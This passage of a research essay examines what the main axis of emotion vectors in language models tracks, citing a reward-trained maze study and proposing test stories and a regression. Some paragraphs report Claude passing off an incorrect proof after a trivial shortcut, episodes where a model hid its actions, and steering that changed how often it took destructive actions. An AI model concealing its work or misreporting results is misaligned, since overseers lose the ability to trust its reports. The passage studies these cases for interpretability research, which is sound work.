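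Pleasantness and preference were strongly related in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but later Claude models show a different pattern. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) points to a similar analysis in Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview. Across the models examined there, emotion vectors' activity on preferred tasks correlated with arousal at 0.35 to 0.43, but with valence at only −0.14 to 0.22. Anthropic concluded that the vectors tracked engagement rather than positive feeling. If so, the strong relation in Sonnet 4.5 may depend on the model or on the choice of activities.

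### An axis found with rewards

A positive tone is hard to separate from things going well when the test material is emotion words or reviews. To avoid emotional text, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *How's it going?*, trained language models to move through a maze of tiles with no emotional associations, rewarding some choices and punishing others. They then extracted one vector for rewarded paths and another for punished paths.

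The two vectors point in nearly opposite directions, so they almost form a single axis. The punishment vector makes words about failure and impossibility more likely, and it aligns with the vectors for negative emotions. Outside the maze, steering with it makes models describe themselves more negatively, refuse more often, express more uncertainty and repeatedly go back over their reasoning. The reward vector has the opposite effects.

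Han and colleagues call this a "functional welfare" axis because it seems to represent whether things are going well or badly for the model, judged by its goals. They do not claim that a model experiences anything. The results held when they changed which tiles earned rewards, and when they tested other model families and sizes.

The match with negative emotions suggests that emotional valence is related to something other than the tone of a text, since the maze had no tone to learn from. But the axis doesn't seem to come from reward. The vectors also worked in models that had never been trained on the maze, including ones trained only to predict text. Most of the effects remained when the researchers replaced rewards with ordinary training on examples. Maze training apparently used a distinction that the models had already learned from text.

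The axis could distinguish success from failure. Stories about joy are often about success, and stories about fear are often about something that may soon go wrong, so a model that tracks how well things are going would separate the two emotions. General good–bad meaning could also explain a match between the emotion and reward axes, because success is good and failure is bad. A direct comparison would measure the angle between the reward axis and the first principal component of 171 emotion vectors in the same model.

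### Emotions and situations

Peiris raises an objection to all emotion vectors. The stories used to build them contain situations as well as feelings, and the two usually go together, so a vector labeled "desperate" might represent a character running out of options, whether or not the character feels desperate. Peiris suggests that models organize situations by properties such as how constrained someone is, whether anyone is watching and whether an action can be undone. Emotion vectors would then capture only the part of this information that people describe in emotional language.

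An episode in the Mythos Preview report fits this view. Claude tried to prove something that could not be proved. The "desperate" vector became more active as its attempts failed and less active when it settled on a trivial shortcut. The "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors then rose as it presented an incorrect proof. Peiris argues that positive emotions are out of place here because the model had achieved nothing, but that seems too strong, since people are often satisfied with proofs that turn out to be wrong. The episode suggests that the vectors follow the model's own estimate of its progress, which is close to what Han and colleagues describe.

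Steering results in the same report are harder to reconcile with an axis of moral goodness. Steering with positive emotion vectors made the model more likely to take destructive actions, and steering with negative ones made it less likely. If the positive vectors mainly represented moral goodness, we'd expect the reverse. Feeling good or believing that things are going well could plausibly make a model hesitate less. However, these experiments used individual emotion vectors rather than PC1, and a vector such as "paranoid" might reduce destructive actions by making the model more careful.

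Peiris proposes measuring emotion vector activations in two episodes in which the model hid what it was doing. Anthropic had analyzed both episodes with a sparse autoencoder, which found active features for concealment and manipulation. If the emotion vector activations stayed flat, much of what mattered in those episodes would lie outside the emotion space. The experiment would test whether emotion vectors can warn of dangerous behavior, but it wouldn't show what PC1 represents among the emotions.

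Claude's emotion vectors seem to represent whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, whether it belongs to the user, Claude or a character, rather than simply follow the tone of the preceding text. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages whose emotional content differed from what a suitable reply would express, such as a user cheerfully announcing a plan to drive all night without sleep. The vectors' activity at the end of the user's message correlated at only 0.11 with their activity just before Claude's reply, whereas a running average of tone would change little between those two points. The activity just before the reply also predicted the reply's emotional content better (0.87) than the activity at the end of the user's message did (0.59).

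### Pleasant but bad, unpleasant but good

The best way to separate these readings is to test emotions for which they make different predictions. Gloating and smugness feel good, but gloating is unkind and smugness is unattractive. A smug person may also be wrong about how well things are going. Guilt feels bad, but people often think better of a wrongdoer who feels it. Compassion can be painful, but it is admirable.

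A test could use stories like these:

| Story | How the character feels | Is the character behaving well? | Are things going well for the character? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A bully gloats over a rival's ruin | Good | No | Yes |
| A smug mayor ignores warnings of a flood that will ruin him | Good | No | No |
| A guilty driver confesses and wins forgiveness | Bad | Yes | Yes |
| A nurse feels compassion for a patient she can't save | Bad | Yes | No |

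If PC1 follows feeling, the first two stories should fall toward its pleasant end. If it follows moral goodness, the last two should, and if it follows success, the first and third should. Four more stories would complete the eight combinations of the three properties, which would make the properties uncorrelated and let researchers estimate the effect of each separately. One of the missing combinations is ordinary joy, in which a happy character behaves well and succeeds.

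Researchers would need to compute PC1 from ordinary emotion stories before scoring the new ones, because including the new stories in the PCA could change the axis. They should also use many topics and choose a layer where PC1 follows valence. The tone of the prose is a fourth property, which writers could vary by telling the same events in warm, flat or disapproving language.

A cheaper version would use the existing emotion vectors. People could rate each emotion word twice, once for how the emotion feels and once for how good it is to have it, and a regression could estimate each rating's contribution to PC1:

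PC1ᵢ = b × pleasantnessᵢ + c × goodnessᵢ + errorᵢ

The difficulty is that the two ratings probably rise and fall together for most words. If all the variables have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of b or c is about

√[(1 − R²) / ((N − 3)(1 − ρ²))]

where N is the number of words, R² is the share of the variance in PC1 that the ratings explain, and ρ is the correlation between the two ratings. Suppose R² is 0.5. With 161 words and ρ = 0.9, the standard error is 0.13. With 45 words it rises to 0.25, too large to tell most plausible answers apart. But 45 words chosen to bring ρ down to 0.5 would again give 0.13, so a short list with plenty of words like "smug" and "guilty" would be about as informative as the full list.

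The words at the ends of PC1, such as those for fear and joy in Claude, are a first clue to what it measures. *Emotion Geometry in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) repeated the method on Gemma 4 31B, a newer Google model, and found "hysterical", "terrified", "tormented" and "disturbed" at one end and "optimistic", "kind", "cheerful" and "happy" at the other. The words at the two ends are nearly the same in Gemma 2 27B.

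If PC1 were mainly about moral goodness, words such as "hostile" and "spiteful" should be at the negative end. Instead, the words there are about fear and torment, which are terrible to feel but not immoral. This suggests that PC1 measures either how good or bad an emotion feels or a judgment of how well things are going. "Optimistic" fits the judgment reading especially well, because it describes an expectation that things will turn out well.

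"Kind" is near the positive end in both Gemma models, although it describes how someone treats other people more than how they feel. This is easy to explain if the axis measures general good–bad meaning rather than feeling. But stories about kindness also tend to be warm and end well, so the word's position could reflect the feelings or outcomes in those stories.

A few extreme words aren't enough to tell whether the axis measures feeling, text sentiment or reward. But "smug", "guilty", "spiteful" and "empathetic" are all among the 171 emotions, so researchers could look up their positions on PC1 in Hollowell's published vectors without generating new stories.
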